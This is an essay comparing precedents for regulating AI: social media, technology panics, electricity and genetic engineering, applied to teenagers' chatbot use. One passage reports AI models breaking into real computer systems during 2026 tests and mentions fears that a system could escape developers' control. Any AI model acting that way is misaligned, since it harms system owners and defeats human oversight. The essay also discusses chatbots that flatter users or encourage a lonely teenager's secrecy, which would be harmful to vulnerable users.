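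Collingridge's point that late control is slow and expensive is one argument for acting early. Another is that removing a cause doesn't always undo its effect. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) give the example of people who have spent years learning a language with an app. If an experiment took the app away for a week, they would still speak the language, so the experiment would find almost no effect even though the app had taught them a great deal. If social media changed people's habits or politics over many years, removing it might not change them back, so preventing such a change could be much easier than reversing it.

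### Fears about new media recur

Many psychologists think the argument exaggerates what social media did, and that people fear AI partly because it is new. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a cycle with four stages. Adults worry about what a new technology is doing to children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to guide them, so they start again with the same questions asked about the previous technology. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

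Radio and comic books went through this cycle. Americans owned 17 million radio sets in 1932 and 44 million in 1940, and a parenting magazine complained that parents were powerless to shut radio out of their homes. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The campaign against comics led to restrictions, but teenage aggression continued. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* suggests that this keeps happening because people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they grew up with it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies the idea to AI and predicts that some present worries will fade, as worries about portable cameras did.

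But recurring fears don't show that a new technology is safe. Suppose that one in five new media seriously harms young people, and that adults panic about 90 percent of the harmful ones and 80 percent of the harmless ones. Once a panic has started, the chance that the technology is harmful is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

The figure was 20 percent before anyone panicked. With these invented figures, a panic is almost no evidence in either direction, so we need other evidence.

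That evidence is disputed. The US National Academies concluded in 2024 that published research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) agree in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, which examines 25 prominent reviews. Most of the studies underlying those reviews measured social media use and mental health at a single moment, so they couldn't show whether apps made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers used apps more. In two of the analyses that pooled earlier studies, effects were smaller or more consistent in higher-quality studies.

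The other side relies on a wider range of evidence. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, includes reports from parents, teachers and clinicians. It cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44 percent of parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. Parents' views are useful for deciding what to study, but parents are also the people most likely to distrust something they didn't grow up with. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a review of five years of research, finds that scientists still can't make robust causal claims, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that some design features are inherently harmful.

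Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a better reason not to dismiss the harm, which is that experiments on individuals can miss effects that spread between people. In one experiment, Facebook showed users a message about voting, along with how many others had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. Counting only the first group would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect. Both harms and benefits could spread in the same way.

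Orben has since also responded to people who use the cycle as a reason to wait. In a 2025 article in *Science*, which the University of Cambridge summarizes, Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that technology companies use the slow pace of research to resist rules. They propose public registries where people can report harm, and a standard they call "minimum viable evidence". Under this standard, researchers would start testing remedies before proving what caused a problem, and would need less evidence to begin if a company had obstructed them.

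So the first premise is uncertain for teenagers' mental health. The evidence is stronger for other effects, such as the spread of violent rumors, but chatbots are less likely to have those effects.

### The precedent of electricity

Others think social media is the wrong precedent for AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because many industries use them, and each industry has to work out how to do so.

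Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't supply half until around 1920. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and they gained little by swapping the engine for one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

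People made electricity reasonably safe without predicting all its effects. Insurers paid for laboratories that tested appliances, a national wiring code appeared in 1897, and in 1907 states began to regulate what power companies charged. But as late as the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity, and the government had to lend money to extend the lines.

This history suggests different policies from those Sanders and Schneier propose. Hospitals, banks and schools would each have rules for their own uses of AI, and governments would worry less about addiction and more about who is left out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's drawbacks to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality.

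Electricity is a good precedent for an AI product used in an accounting department. It is a poor one when someone talks to the same product every night, and social media fits that use better. A power company sends the same current to every house, while a chatbot company can learn what each customer likes to hear and supply more of it, as Facebook could. Narayanan has also worked on social media, and co-wrote the paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues on how to study its effects.

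### Harm that no later law could repair

A third group objects that the comparison with social media makes AI sound too safe. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn From the Techlash*, a Tech Policy Press piece by someone who worked on safety at TikTok, argues that many problems in AI closely resemble those of social networks, but that the stakes are higher and there is less time to correct mistakes.

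Social networks did their harm through people, such as those who read a rumor and then attacked someone. An AI agent can act without a person in between, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. Some researchers fear that a more capable system could escape its developers' control or help someone make a deadly virus. Meta could settle with the states 22 years after it launched Facebook, but a settlement would be no use after a catastrophe like that.

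Genetic engineering is a closer precedent for this danger. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results were dangerous. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

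Asilomar shows that people can act before they have proof of harm and loosen the rules later. It doesn't show that a pause can prevent a disaster, because the danger turned out to be small. It may also be hard to repeat with AI, because many of the biologists depended on public grants, which the government could withhold to enforce its rules, while AI companies get their money from investors and customers.

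Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise behind this objection. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect people and organizations to remain in control of AI. If they are right, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

The main disagreement is over whether an AI could do irreparable damage before anyone could stop it. Someone who thinks there is even a 2 percent chance of this has good reason to want models tested for dangerous abilities before release. The history of social media alone would give little reason for such tests. They don't conflict with rules about advertising or children, so a government could require both.

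### A chatbot used by teenagers

The choice of precedent makes a practical difference. A 14-year-old might use a chatbot for homework in the afternoon and then, late at night, tell it about being lonely. Mansfield and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which four in five British teenagers aged 13 to 17 were using generative AI.

| Precedent | Likely source of harm | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Social networks | A product that learns to hold people's attention | Check ages, keep ads away from minors, limit daily use and change the design |
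| Radio and comics | Adults who overreact | Find out what teenagers do with chatbots before restricting them |
| Electricity | Unsafe products and unequal access | Set safety standards, let schools make their own rules and pay for access where families can't |
| Genetic engineering | An accident that nobody can undo | Test for dangerous abilities before release |

Applying the Meta settlement's two-hour daily limit to the chatbot could cut off the homework and still allow a harmful twenty-minute conversation. Copying the ban on ads would change little for this teenager, because OpenAI already keeps ads out of accounts it believes belong to minors.

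A better approach would be to look for the shared cause of harm. If the harm comes from a product that learns to give people what they respond to, regulators could forbid companies from training chatbots on minors' approval or from making chatbots act like a close friend. Kirk's trials of relationship-seeking chatbots give some support for the second rule, but the participants were adults, and nobody has run a comparable trial with teenagers.

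Researchers who have the radio panic in mind would want such a trial before any rule. Mansfield and colleagues oppose blanket limits on age or time, and past examples support their position. From 2011 to 2021 South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and research suggested that the law had no effect. Mansfield and colleagues propose starting with interviews and observation, then running experiments on measures such as content filters. This could take years, and a 14-year-old may be an adult before the results are in. Orben and Matias's proposal to test remedies early would shorten the wait.

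The electricity precedent leads to product testing, which Tom Siegel also wants. Siegel founded Google's trust and safety team and now runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. Claims Journal's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children* (2026) reports that he thinks AI companies are repeating social media's mistakes and wants independent standards, similar to crash tests for cars. He also wants stronger age checks and a switch that turns off AI answers in Google Search. Google replied that parents can already block a child's access to its search engine entirely, but that doesn't let a family keep ordinary search without the AI answers.

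The genetic engineering precedent is least relevant to this teenager. Tests for dangerous abilities protect everyone from a model that could help build a weapon, but a model could pass all of them and still encourage a lonely child to stop seeing friends.

In a crash test for chatbots, testers could pose as a lonely 14-year-old for several weeks and record whether the chatbot encourages secrecy, discourages contact with friends or fails to suggest help in a crisis. They wouldn't have to decide first whether chatbots are more like Facebook or radio. They would need to be independent, though, and Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the backers of Siegel's institute. In the United States, insurers pay for some of the best-known car crash tests, and they save money when cars are safer. AI companies are less suitable sponsors because they could lose customers if their products scored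 badly.
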